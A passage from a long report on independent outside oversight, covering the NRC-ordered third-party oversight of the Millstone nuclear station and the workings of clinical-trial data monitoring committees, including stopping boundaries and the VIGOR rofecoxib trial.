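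The NRC now has a standard procedure for outside assessments at plants in serious difficulty. It sorts plants by performance, and inspection procedure 95003 applies to those in column 4, which have multiple or repeated serious weaknesses. Under the current text, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022), inspectors evaluate a safety culture assessment that the company has obtained from a third party and also carry out their own, so a weak or flattering report from the company's assessors shouldn't by itself determine the NRC's conclusion.

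Several parts of the procedure would have been useful at Davis-Besse. Most inspectors must come from other regional offices or headquarters, so they are less familiar with the plant. They check whether audits by quality assurance staff and outside organisations are effective, and whether employees feel free to raise concerns. They must also consider whether the NRC itself noticed the plant's decline and responded properly.

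But the procedure starts only after the NRC recognises that a plant is performing badly. Davis-Besse had a good rating until workers found the hole, so the NRC would have had no grounds to use the procedure there while the acid was still causing damage.

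## Millstone, 1996–1999: outside oversight ordered by the regulator

In October 1996 the NRC ordered the owner of the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut to hire an outside firm to monitor how managers treated employees who raised safety concerns. The company had already shut down all three Millstone reactors and could not restart any of them without the approval of the NRC's commissioners. The firm it hired, Little Harbor Consultants, could only advise, like a review board, but it reported its findings to both the company and the NRC.

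### What had gone wrong at the three reactors

A reactor's design basis is the set of requirements its equipment must meet for the plant's safety analysis to hold. In the autumn of 1995, NRC investigators found that refuelling and spent fuel cooling at Unit 1 did not seem to match the unit's safety analysis report, according to *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper from the head of the NRC's staff to the commissioners. The company, Northeast Nuclear Energy, looked into the causes and found that Units 2 and 3 might have similar discrepancies.

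Northeast Utilities shut Unit 2 in February 1996 because debris could have plugged valves in an emergency cooling system. In March it shut Unit 3 because some of the valves that seal off the containment building did not meet NRC requirements. In June the NRC moved all three units to the watch-list category for plants that should stay shut until their owners showed substantial improvement.

Millstone employees had been taking complaints about safety and retaliation to the NRC since the late 1980s, at an average of 42 a year. The company's own reviewers had been reporting the reasons since 1991, including that management "tended to punish rather than reward employees who raised safety concerns". In 1996 an NRC review group examined ten years of cases and confirmed this, but Callan notes that none of its findings were new. Northeast had been told of the same problems several times and had not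 dealt with them effectively.

The NRC thought the two problems were connected. Once people started looking, they found so many deficiencies at the three units that some employees had probably noticed problems earlier and kept quiet.

### Two orders and two outside teams

The first order, issued on 14 August 1996, required Northeast to hire an outside team to check, for selected plant systems, whether the company's programme had found and fixed the departures from the design basis and would prevent new ones.

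The second order, issued on 24 October, required Northeast to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them. Northeast also had to hire a different kind of outsider to oversee how it carried out the plan. This overseer had to win employees' trust to find out whether they were afraid of their supervisors, which engineers comparing valves with drawings did not need to do.

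The main terms are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996):

- Nobody in the firm could have had direct, previous involvement with the Millstone activities that the firm would oversee.
- Northeast proposed the firm, but the NRC had to approve it. The firm then wrote its own oversight plan, which also needed NRC approval.
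- The firm's staff had unfettered access to the site once they had met the NRC's security requirements.
- The firm reported its findings and recommendations to the NRC and the company concurrently, at least once a quarter. Northeast had to respond to every recommendation.
- Oversight would continue until the company's performance showed, to the NRC's satisfaction, that it had corrected the conditions behind the order.

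The order also required the oversight firm to encourage employees who brought it a safety concern to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If an employee would do neither, the firm had to pass the concern to the NRC and limit who learned the employee's name. This kept the firm from becoming a substitute for the company's own complaints system, which was what needed repair.

The independence test covered only past work at Millstone, not financial ties, so a firm that had never worked there but hoped for years of business from the plant's owner could have passed. NRC staff partly closed this gap by asking both Northeast and Little Harbor to certify under oath that Little Harbor and its members were financially independent of Northeast. The contract between the two firms also barred Little Harbor from any work at the parent company's facilities for 12 months after the order closed.

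The condition for ending the oversight is even vaguer, with no date or numerical target. The NRC wrote in its covering letter to Northeast (1996) that it expected to reconsider the need for a third party 12 to 24 months after the company began to carry out its plan. Without a fixed end date, managers at least could not simply wait for the oversight to expire.

### How Little Harbor worked

Northeast proposed Little Harbor in December 1996. NRC staff read the members' résumés, interviewed each at length by telephone and gave conditional approval in April 1997. They approved the oversight plan in July, almost nine months after the order. Little Harbor had already started work, at the risk of having to redo it.

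Its president, John Beck, had chaired a senior review team at Comanche Peak, a Texas plant that needed third-party review to get a licence. Another member had coordinated an employee concerns programme at a different plant, and a third was a lawyer who specialised in wrongful dismissal. Billie Garde, a principal on the team, had often criticised the NRC's handling of harassment complaints, so a company that wanted a lenient overseer would probably not have chosen her.

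Little Harbor first reviewed Northeast's plan, and in May 1997 it told the company that the plan was an adequate approach but did not cover everything in the order and had no clear criteria for success. In July it reported that the employee concerns programme, the office that took complaints, was not following its own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in it. Northeast revised the plan and the programme. By November Little Harbor saw better leadership and training, and in December it told the commissioners that the programme was working effectively.

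Little Harbor also interviewed employees from every work group and department, using a fixed set of questions. It spoke to 239 people in the summer of 1997, which gave a baseline, and 298 in February 1998. The questions covered whether they would raise a concern, whether they expected managers to handle it properly, and what the general atmosphere was like. Such interviews can reach people who have never complained, including those who were too frightened to and so don't appear in complaint files.

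In the summer of 1997, Northeast disciplined present and former training staff, and then took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. Both cases led to fears that others would stop speaking up. Little Harbor investigated each case independently and issued formal reports. The company reversed its action against the contractors and set up a board of senior managers to review serious disciplinary measures before they took effect. The incidents are evidence that the old habits persisted after the order, but also that managers now corrected themselves within months.

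Little Harbor, Northeast and the NRC held nine public meetings near the site between May 1997 and April 1998. Beck told the commissioners that the company had never denied his team information or kept it out of a meeting, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999).

Little Harbor's first quarterly report, in November 1997, mostly referred readers to slides from earlier meetings, and NRC staff did not think it was detailed enough. Until early 1998, the firm also did not formally track what Northeast had done about its recommendations, which was strange because the plant's main failing was not following up on advice. Little Harbor corrected both problems after NRC staff reviewed its work.

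### Measuring a safety-conscious work environment

The NRC and the company needed some way to tell whether employees felt free to speak. Northeast adopted four criteria for restart:

1. Employees are willing to raise concerns.
2. Managers evaluate, prioritise and resolve them effectively.
3. The employee concerns programme deals well with whatever managers have failed to settle.
4. Managers find and fix the parts of the organisation where people don't feel free to speak.

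Little Harbor sorted its own list of 12 attributes of a strong safety culture under the four criteria. It rated each attribute and criterion on a colour scale from red (a significant weakness) through three grades of yellow to green (world class). Anything below the middle yellow was unacceptable for restart. The ratings were judgements based on the interviews, site events and reviews of company programmes, and Little Harbor also set the pass mark. NRC staff examined the firm's files and considered the ratings well supported.

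Callan's paper also has several figures that people could count:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' average rating of their leaders, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 (November 1996) | 5.80 (November 1997) |
| Concerns taken to the company | 96 (1996) | 199 (1997) |
| Allegations taken to the NRC | 71 (1996) | 74 (1997) |
| Share of closed NRC allegations that proved to have substance | 28% (1996) | 20% (1997) |
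| "Focus areas", or groups with known problems over speaking up | 33 (mid-1997) | 9 (March 1998) |

The doubling of concerns was probably a good sign. NRC staff reasoned that employees seemed willing to trust the company, since they were now taking concerns to it far more often than to the regulator. The company had confirmed about 55% of the concerns from each year, so the additional ones were no more frivolous than the earlier ones. Some of the increase must also have come from the growth of the complaints office, from three or four full-time staff before the order to about 25. Less encouragingly, the NRC received 74 allegations about Millstone in 1997, the most for any American nuclear site.

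The fall in the number of focus areas is the weakest evidence of improvement, because during this period Northeast stopped listing a group as a focus area if it caught the problem early and had begun to act. NRC staff accepted the new policy but pointed out that the count might no longer be a useful indicator. They were right to question the figure, since a company waiting for permission to restart has a strong reason to prefer definitions that lower its numbers, even if nobody intends to deceive.

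### From Little Harbor's ratings to restart

The October order required Northeast to have a plan and an approved overseer at work before any restart, but the commissioners could have let the company restart against Little Harbor's advice or kept the reactors shut despite its approval. In practice, Little Harbor's opinion mattered a great deal. Northeast made the firm's agreement one of its own conditions for restart, along with the agreement of a panel of employees. The NRC staff's standards for the work environment also included a completed restart assessment from Little Harbor, with written reasons.

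On 7 April 1998 Little Harbor rated Northeast acceptable for restart on all four criteria. Of the people it had contacted about the employee concerns programme, 88% said they would use it again. Many of Little Harbor's roughly 111 recommendations were still unsettled, but it evidently did not think they had to delay the restart. It was fully satisfied with the company's response to 43 and had accepted 24 more while it monitored the results. It still had to evaluate 40 responses, and Northeast had not yet answered the last four recommendations.

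Later that month, NRC staff recommended restart as far as this issue was concerned. They had reviewed 18 of the company's case files and sent a team to evaluate both Northeast and Little Harbor, but they relied considerably on Little Harbor's findings. The commissioners also had to be satisfied with the design checks, quality assurance and the backlog of repairs. They authorised Unit 3's restart on 15 June, on condition that Little Harbor stayed, and the reactor started up in July.

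### Unit 3 after restart, and what the recovery cost

Unit 3 ran without significant events in its first six months, but not smoothly. Lee Olivier, Northeast's new chief nuclear officer, told the commissioners in January 1999 that the company was not satisfied with the unit. He said the operators had handled disturbances well but had had "too many opportunities to perform", and he blamed much of this on a backlog of repairs to systems not related to safety. Nancy Burton of Fish Unlimited, a fisheries conservation group, cited five outages since July, including a three-week outage that began with the reactor at full power.

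The evidence on the work environment was more encouraging. The NRC was now receiving less than one allegation a month from Millstone, down from 40 or 50 a year in some earlier years. In a company survey in December 1998, 84.7% of respondents said the site had a healthy safety-conscious work environment, though this figure may be too favorable because the employer ran the survey.

Unit 3 had been out of service for more than two years. The outage must have cost Northeast far more than its consultants did, though engineering work would have taken most of that time anyway. The company also had to pay for the enlarged complaints office, repeated surveys and training for supervisors. Little Harbor itself remarked on the "extraordinary level of resources" that went into the work environment. Olivier found the company's processes effective but cumbersome, and said it was still difficult to get work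 done at Millstone. Garde hoped the company could phase out many of the special arrangements over the next two years, as ordinary supervisors learned to settle concerns themselves.

### The decision to close the order

Little Harbor had once proposed ending the order when its own presence no longer made a difference. In November 1998 it told the NRC it would support ending its role. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) then recommended that the commissioners close the order. Travers, who had succeeded Callan, acknowledged "some fragility" in Millstone's programmes. The company was about to reorganise and planned to cut its managers from about 126 to 58.

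Northeast wanted to keep Little Harbor on for periodic assessments, which meant removing the 12-month ban on further work from the contract. The ban was meant to stop the firm from writing overly positive reports in the hope of being hired again. NRC staff did not object to dropping it, because they thought Little Harbor had been suitably critical for 20 months and local people trusted it.

Several local groups thought the timing was wrong. John Markowicz, vice chairman of Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, agreed that Little Harbor no longer needed to be there full time, but he wanted the order to keep it on call until Unit 2 had restarted and the reorganisation was over. He also pointed to a new report by the NRC's inspector general, which criticised how the agency's staff had handled harassment complaints at Millstone. He argued that employees who distrusted the company's complaints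 office might now distrust the NRC too, and that Little Harbor gave them somewhere else to go. His argument was strong because the order treated the NRC as the safe alternative for anyone afraid of the company.

Friends of a Safe Millstone, a residents' group that was pleased with much of the company's progress, also wanted Little Harbor to remain available. Fish Unlimited and the Citizens Awareness Network called for the NRC to suspend Millstone's licence. A group of employees told the commissioners that the work environment was strong and that staff trusted management.

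In March 1999 the commissioners voted four to one to close the order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) records their reasons. All five wanted some outside review to continue, and they differed mainly over whether it should be compulsory. Greta Dicus thought Northeast had earned the chance to show its commitment without an order. Nils Diaz supported keeping Little Harbor as a consultant for a fixed period, partly so that employees could still bring it safety issues. Jeffrey Merrifield wanted the company to reconfirm that it would continue the audits until the fragility was gone, and Edward McGaffigan agreed.

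The chairman, Shirley Jackson, voted against closing the order unless the NRC made the audits binding through a modified order or a licence amendment. She noted that the staff's case for ending compulsory oversight relied partly on audits that the company had only promised to commission. She seems to have had the better argument. If Northeast meant to carry out the audits anyway, a legal duty to do so until Unit 2 and the reorganisation were settled would have added little to its burden.

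### The company paid and the regulator decided

Northeast chose the candidate, Little Harbor, and paid its bills, which would normally be a reason to distrust its findings. At the January meeting McGaffigan spoke of Little Harbor keeping its independence "to the degree one can maintain independence of the person paying your check". A company that chooses its own reviewer may pick a lenient one, but Northeast needed one the NRC would believe. The NRC could reject the firm, send back its plan or disbelieve its findings, and the reactors would have stayed shut in the meantime.

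The simultaneous reports also helped, because managers could not soften a finding before the regulator saw it. The public meetings then made it awkward for anyone to change their account later. When Jackson asked how the NRC could be sure of the firm's objectivity once it worked for Northeast by choice, Beck answered that the public and the NRC would receive its reports at the same time as the company. Publication is a weaker safeguard than he suggested, because readers can't see what the firm decided to leave out.

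For this reason, the ban on later work should have been taken more seriously. It was meant to remove a temptation while the overseer was still making its judgements, which works only if the overseer expects the ban to hold. Little Harbor may well have been as independent as the staff believed, but the next overseer to sign such a contract could reasonably expect a waiver if it had good relations with the company.

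The NRC also relied on Little Harbor to a worrying degree. Jackson pressed the staff on whether they had questioned employees themselves. They had spoken to some, and a contractor had visited the site about every three weeks, but they had not done their own rigorous interviews because Little Harbor had already done them. If Little Harbor's interviewers had misread the workforce, the NRC might not have found out. The agency could have checked their findings with little effort by repeating a small number of the interviews.

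Millstone also had new managers and closer attention from the NRC, which had created a special office for it, so, as at Davis-Besse, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from outside oversight. Little Harbor's general diagnosis was much the same as the one Northeast had been receiving since 1991, but Northeast now had to answer each recommendation while the NRC watched and kept its reactors shut. The timing also mattered. Little Harbor did most of its work while Northeast still needed permission to restart, whereas at Davis-Besse the NRC ordered outside assessments only as it approved the restart in 2004.

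## Data monitoring committees: how outsiders decide whether a trial should go on

A data monitoring committee, which many trials call a data and safety monitoring board, is a panel of outsiders that reviews a clinical trial while it is still running. It advises the sponsor, the company or institution that initiates the trial and is responsible for it. Like a nuclear review board, the committee cannot stop anything by itself. But it sees the most important results before the sponsor's managers do, while the board at Davis-Besse depended on papers from the plant's staff.

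### From the Greenberg report to the current rules

By the early 1960s, some clinical trials had data monitoring committees. Most were large trials in which US government agencies tested whether a treatment saved lives. In 1967, in a paper now known as the Greenberg report, outside advisers to the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, proposed a formal committee to monitor a trial's results as they came in. They reasoned that this monitoring was needed to protect patients, but that people closely involved in a trial might not be able to judge its results objectively. This account comes from *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the main guidance on the subject from the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

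Drug companies began using data monitoring committees later, mostly from the 1990s. By then, more of their trials measured deaths or serious illness, and they ran more trials jointly with government agencies that often required a committee.

US regulations require a data monitoring committee only for trials that test an emergency treatment on patients who cannot give consent, such as people who arrive at hospital unconscious. For these trials, the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, requires an independent committee "to exercise oversight of the clinical investigation". The sponsor can set up a new committee or use an existing one, according to the FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), but it cannot obtain a waiver.

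For all other trials the FDA only makes recommendations. It advises sponsors to have a committee for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness. It does not recommend one for most other studies, partly because a short trial of a drug for mild symptoms may end before a committee can usefully meet.

The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a proposed replacement for the agency's 2006 guidance. It takes into account that the committees have spread to smaller trials and rarer diseases, and that some companies now use one committee to oversee all of a drug's trials. In July 2026 the FDA still listed it as a draft not in effect, so the 2006 guidance remains current.

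The international standard is just as permissive. Drug regulators agree common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), a sponsor "may consider" setting up a committee. If it does, the members should have relevant expertise and "managed conflicts of interest", follow written procedures and document their decisions. ICH first adopted this revision in January 2025. It took effect in the European Union that July, as Kim and Livornese had expected in *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline* (2025), and the FDA published it as final guidance in September, according to The CRC Toolkit, a website for trial staff.

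A drug company could therefore legally run most large trials without a committee. That would be a commercial risk, though, because the company needs the FDA to believe the results when it applies to sell the drug. Companies probably keep using committees more because of this risk than because of the regulations.

### The charter and the members

Suppose a company wants to test a new heart drug on several thousand patients. Half, chosen at random, get the drug and the rest get a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. The company expects about 500 deaths during the trial and wants a committee to review the results after every 100 deaths.

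The company and the committee first agree on a charter, which sets the committee's rules. Either side may draft it. It covers when the committee meets, what data it receives, who may attend each part of a meeting and which recommendations it can make. The FDA wants both sides to settle the charter before anyone analyses the results, and preferably before the first patient joins, since people who had already seen the results could write rules to suit them. The agency may also ask to read the charter in advance.

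The FDA's 2024 draft would add procedures for removing members and disbanding the committee, including how the sponsor would inform the FDA and give its reasons. A company could still disband a troublesome committee, but it would be harder to do so without the FDA knowing.

The sponsor usually appoints the members, sometimes together with the steering committee that manages the trial. Three members can be enough. Most members are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician. The FDA considers it particularly important that the chair has served on such committees before, because members look to the chair for guidance on scientific questions as well as procedure.

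To avoid conflicts of interest, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their fees, and the 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. Doctors who are enrolling patients in the trial should not serve either, because if they knew the drug was doing badly, they might start to recruit different patients or watch them differently. The FDA also warns against appointing people with strong views on the treatment, which it calls an intellectual conflict of interest. That is sensible but hard to apply, because the specialists who know most about a treatment have usually formed an opinion of it.

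Ideally, the committee meets once before the trial starts, when it can suggest changes to the trial plan and, most importantly, agree with the sponsor on what would justify stopping early.

### One review, from the data to the recommendation

When the heart trial reaches its 200th death, somebody has to sort the deaths by treatment. The resulting interim data are unblinded, meaning they show which treatment each group received. The FDA prefers that an independent statistician do this work, someone who does not work for the sponsor and has no say in changes to the trial. The statistician presents the analysis to the committee but is not a member and has no vote.

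Traditionally the trial's own chief statistician did this work, and in 2006 the FDA acknowledged that the arrangement had mostly worked well. But it objected that the chief statistician also sits in meetings about how to run the trial. If colleagues propose a change, the statistician knows whether it would help the drug look effective and may reveal this through a facial expression. An outside statistician avoids this problem but knows the trial less well and still works under a contract the sponsor pays for.

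The statistician's report has two parts. The open part has combined figures for all patients, such as how many have joined, how many have dropped out and how promptly hospitals send in their data. The closed part compares the drug with the placebo. In case a copy is lost, the statistician may label the groups A and B and send the key separately.

Meetings are divided in the same way. The sponsor's staff, the trial's doctors and sometimes FDA officials can join the open session, where they explain practical problems and answer questions. They leave before the closed session, where only the members and the statistician discuss how the two groups are doing. If a sponsor insists on attending the closed session too, the FDA recommends that members be able to meet again alone.

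The closed session is necessary because much of the harm a drug can do cannot be detected in individual cases. The FDA's example is heart attacks in a trial of a diabetes drug. Diabetics have more heart attacks than other people anyway, so no doctor can tell whether the drug caused a particular one. The harm can be seen only when someone compares the number of heart attacks in the two groups. The ethics boards that approve a trial at each hospital generally do not see that comparison.

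The committee keeps separate minutes for its open and closed sessions. The closed minutes normally stay with the committee until the trial is over, when the FDA can ask for them and for the data behind each review. The sponsor gets a written report, which may contain little more than the sentence "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed." That is the usual recommendation. The committee can also recommend changing the trial, pausing recruitment or ending the trial, and it should then give the sponsor only as much data as it needs to decide.

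### Why the sponsor must not see the results

A sponsor often has good reasons to change a trial that runs for several years. Suppose that halfway through the heart trial, another company's study suggests that deaths and heart attacks combined are a better measure than deaths alone. A sponsor that knows nothing about its own interim results can switch to the combined measure without arousing suspicion. If its managers already know that patients on the drug are having fewer heart attacks, the same change could be an attempt to rig the trial. Even honest managers could not be sure that the knowledge had not influenced them, and outsiders could not measure its influence.

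News of the results could also spread. Patients who heard that the placebo group was doing worse might leave the trial, and doctors might stop enrolling people. The FDA points out that not knowing the results may also protect a listed company from "securities issues", presumably including suspicions of insider trading.

Sponsors still want to see interim results, for instance to decide whether to build a factory. The FDA advises against it, but suggests ways to limit the damage if the need is compelling. The sponsor should talk to the agency first, put its questions in writing and, where possible, ask only for a yes or no. Only employees who need the answers should get them, and they should then take no further part in managing the trial.

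The sponsor decides whether to accept the committee's recommendation, and the FDA will "rarely, if ever" tell it what to do. But the sponsor's managers have not seen the evidence, so they would have to overrule the committee on the basis of a short explanation and a few figures. This gives the committee's advice more force than that of a nuclear review board, because executives at a nuclear plant can always claim to know their plant better than the board does.

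The FDA learns of disagreements between sponsors and committees less reliably than the British nuclear regulator learns of similar disagreements. The FDA recommends that sponsors report all safety recommendations from the committee, and regulations require sponsors to investigate whether the findings behind such a recommendation must be reported as a serious side effect. But neither the 2006 guidance nor the 2024 draft has an equivalent of the British rule that a company must notify the regulator, with reasons, when it intends to reject advice.

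### Why five looks need a stricter threshold

If the heart drug has no effect, each death is about equally likely to occur in either group, but the groups' death counts will still differ a little by chance. The typical gap, called the standard error, is roughly the square root of the total number of deaths, which is 10 after 100 deaths, 14 after 200 and 22 after 500. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, because a drug with no effect would produce such a gap only 5% of the time.

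That 5% applies to a single look at the results. If a committee looks five times and stops as soon as it sees a significant gap, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%, so about one ineffective drug in seven would appear either to prevent deaths or to cause them. The risk would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the looks were unrelated, but it is lower because each look includes the deaths from earlier ones.

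The remedy is a stopping boundary, a threshold set before the trial begins that an interim result must cross to justify stopping early. The FDA describes such boundaries only in general terms and leaves the choice of method to the sponsor and the committee. One widely used set is named after the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming. For five equally spaced looks at the data, the boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors. The factor 2.04 keeps the total risk of a false alarm over all five looks at 5%.

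In the heart trial the boundaries work out as follows:

| Look | Deaths so far | Gap in deaths needed at the usual 1.96 | O'Brien–Fleming boundary (standard errors) | Gap in deaths needed to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 4.56 | 46 |
| 2 | 200 | 28 | 3.23 | 46 |
| 3 | 300 | 34 | 2.63 | 46 |
| 4 | 400 | 40 | 2.28 | 46 |
| 5 | 500 | 44 | 2.04 | 46 |

The boundary falls with each look when measured in standard errors, but in this trial it is always a gap of 46 deaths between the two groups. After the first 100 deaths, that would mean a split of 73 to 27, which only an extremely effective drug could achieve. After 500, it means 273 to 227. A trial without interim looks would have needed a gap of 44 at the end, so the early looks make the company's final target only slightly harder to reach.

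Suppose that at the second look 118 patients on the placebo have died and 82 on the drug. The gap is 36 deaths, or 2.55 standard errors. In a trial with a single look this would be a clear success, because a drug with no effect would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. But the gap falls short of the second-look boundary of 3.23 standard errors, so a committee that follows the plan recommends continuing the trial.

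If the drug really works as well as it has so far, the next 100 deaths should split about 59 to 41, the gap should grow to 54, and the committee can recommend stopping at the third look. If the early lead was luck, those deaths should split about evenly and the gap should stay near 36, which will not be enough to recommend stopping.

Waiting is uncomfortable because, if the drug works, some patients on the placebo will die who might have lived, and the committee's members are almost the only people who know that this may be happening. The case for waiting is that doctors will rely on the result for far more patients than the trial contains. If the committee stopped the trial too soon and the drug later turned out to be useless, those patients would be taking it for nothing, possibly in place of something better.

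The FDA treats the boundaries as guidelines. Committees usually recommend stopping once a result crosses one, but they may recommend continuing if, for example, the drug is clearly effective but a worrying side effect has begun to appear. They have less freedom to stop a trial for benefit before the result reaches the boundary, because the 5% guarantee then no longer holds and the result may be difficult to interpret.

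A committee can also recommend stopping a trial because it has become futile. If the first 400 deaths in the heart trial had split evenly, the drug would need a split of 73 to 27 in its favor among the last 100 to succeed, and there would be little point in exposing more patients to it. Stopping for futility risks the opposite mistake, abandoning a drug that works, so committees normally estimate that risk first.

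### Why the threshold for harm is lower

If the figures at the second look were reversed, with 118 deaths on the drug and 82 on the placebo, the committee might reasonably recommend stopping, even though the gap would be just as large and just as likely to be due to chance. Under both the 2006 guidance and the 2024 draft, a committee can usually recommend stopping for harm on less proof than it would need to recommend stopping for benefit.

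A committee may stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to stop one for benefit, mainly because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. A false finding of benefit can put a useless drug on the market, while a false finding of harm may deprive patients of a good drug but leaves them with the treatment they have now. Doctors also don't need to be certain that a new drug kills people before they decide against using it, so the extra deaths that certainty would require are hard to justify.

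The FDA recommends that members know which group is which, because committees treat the same gap differently depending on which group is doing better. Some people have argued that committees would be more objective if they saw only groups A and B, but those labels would hide whether the gap favored the treatment.

A fixed numerical rule works less well for harm than for benefit. A trial has one main measure of benefit, whereas a drug can do harm in dozens of ways, many of which nobody predicted. If a committee checks 20 unrelated side effects against the usual 5% threshold, it will get one false alarm on average even if the drug is safe. Sponsors can plan for the harms they foresee, as the organisers of a large trial of hormone replacement therapy did for breast cancer, but for other harms the committee has to judge whether a pattern makes medical sense.

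Members also have to weigh harm against benefit. A rise in serious bleeding might justify stopping a trial of a painkiller but be acceptable in a drug that is preventing deaths. The FDA therefore suggests that when a drug seems to be working, a committee may need to measure a possible harm more precisely before acting on it. The committee can also recommend milder steps than stopping the trial, such as lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk, or warning everyone in the trial so that they can reconsider taking part.

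### Who pays the members, and who is left to appoint

The FDA acknowledged in 2006 that data monitoring committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor", which generally chooses the members, defines their task and pays them. It described independence as a continuum. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance omits the statement that committees are rarely entirely independent, although the sponsor would still choose and pay the members.

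The fees are probably a smaller problem than the hope of further appointments, a pressure that nuclear experts on several utilities' boards also face. The FDA recommends that sponsors identify other committees a candidate serves on, but only those for the same, related or competing products. Stopping boundaries give some protection against this pressure, because a member needs less courage to deliver bad news when following a rule the sponsor approved in advance. They give less protection when the decision rests on judgement, as it often does with side effects.

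Strict conflict-of-interest rules also reduce the number of people who can serve. The FDA acknowledges that the most knowledgeable researchers have usually worked with others in their field, including sponsors. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, asked for more flexibility in its comments on the FDA's draft guidance, arguing that the number of committees was growing while few people were qualified to sit on them. Samsung Bioepis, a South Korean drug company, made the same case for rare diseases and suggested that disclosing a conflict could matter as much as avoiding it.

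The shortage of experts is real, and for a disease that only a handful of doctors study, a rule against past contact with the sponsor could leave nobody to appoint. But disclosure is a poor substitute for independence here, because it works best when outsiders can watch how a person with a conflict behaves. These committees discuss the crucial evidence in private and keep their minutes closed until the trial is over. A safer rule would allow some past work for the sponsor but be strict about current payments. ICH's phrase "managed conflicts of interest" allows either approach.

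PhRMA also objected to applying the draft's safeguards to early trials. These are often exploratory, and the company's scientists need to see the data as they go along, so PhRMA thought an independent statistician might be unnecessary. PhRMA seems right about the statistician, because results can't leak to a company that already has them, but that doesn't remove the need for outside advice on safety. The FDA has suggested a committee for unusually risky early trials, especially when the doctor running the trial also makes the product and so has money or reputation at stake.

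Committees often look at a drug's benefits only to weigh them against its risks, and PhRMA also asked the FDA to confirm that such looks do not oblige a company to use a stricter threshold at the end of the trial. These looks raise the false-positive rate only if someone might stop the trial because of them and claim success. But the FDA had pointed out in 2006 that a committee that sees very persuasive results may recommend stopping for benefit, whatever the purpose of the meeting. PhRMA's position is therefore safe only if the charter rules out stopping early for benefit, and a committee might find that rule hard to obey if the drug was plainly saving lives.

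Some other comments pointed out flaws in the drafting. In one passage, the FDA appears to say that a committee reviewing side effects should not see data on benefits, though elsewhere it insists that the committee needs both. The drug company Regeneron and the medical device association AdvaMed rightly objected to that passage. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation asked the FDA to restore an earlier suggestion, dropped from the draft, that committees include a patient or a patient's relative. Patients may judge differently from doctors how much risk a treatment is worth, so their absence would matter most in decisions that no stopping boundary can settle.

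## Four trials that tested their data monitoring committees

Charters and stopping boundaries give a data monitoring committee little help when a drug causes an unexpected harm, or when the sponsor gives outsiders a misleading account of the results. Both happened in a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib. In a trial of a weight-loss drug, the sponsor published early results that it should have kept confidential. Committees overseeing trials of a cholesterol drug and a COVID-19 treatment recommended stopping, and the people running the trials stopped them.

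### VIGOR: heart attacks in a trial about stomachs

In January 1999 the drug company Merck began a trial called VIGOR to find out whether rofecoxib, which it sold as Vioxx, was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of drugs like rofecoxib, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took one drug or the other. Those on rofecoxib had about half as many serious injuries to the stomach and gut, but more heart attacks.

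Merck started the trial without a standard procedure for collecting information on heart problems, and the monitoring committee had no cardiologist. A defender of the company, replying to the critical BMJ article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, thought that outside rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician made "a fitting line-up" for a trial about stomach problems. They did suit the expected risks, but a sponsor that chooses members this way will usually leave out the specialist in the risk it has overlooked, and the committee then has to notice the gap itself.

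Shortly before the trial ended, this committee recommended that Merck also analyse serious cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes. The trial ran to completion, with 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a gap of more than three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The committee had seen fewer events at its earlier meetings, so its decision to let the trial continue was probably harder than it looks now.

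Doubt was also reasonable because VIGOR had no placebo group. Nobody could tell from its figures whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen was protective. For the patients in the trial, though, the distinction hardly mattered, because either way they were more likely to have a heart attack on rofecoxib than on naproxen. The committee had to judge whether fewer stomach injuries made up for the higher risk of heart attack, and a cardiologist would have been useful.

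Critics also suggested that the committee's chair had a conflict of interest. Merck's defender replied that this came "with particularly ill grace" from doctors whose opinions a plaintiff's lawyer was paying for. The critics' fees are a reason to check their claims, but don't settle whether the chair had a conflict. Even if the chair acted honestly, a committee that meets in private can't easily prove it afterwards, so the same decisions would have been much easier to believe from a chair with no connection to Merck.

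### How three heart attacks went missing

The New England Journal of Medicine published the VIGOR results in November 2000. Five years later three of its editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, announced that the authors had left out three heart attacks, all of them in patients on rofecoxib. The editors printed the figures both ways:

| Patients | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk on rofecoxib |
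|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the three cases | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| All, with the three cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| No medical need for aspirin, without the three cases | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| No medical need for aspirin, with the three cases | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Medical need for aspirin (the same either way) | 8 | 0 | No ratio, because nobody on naproxen had one |

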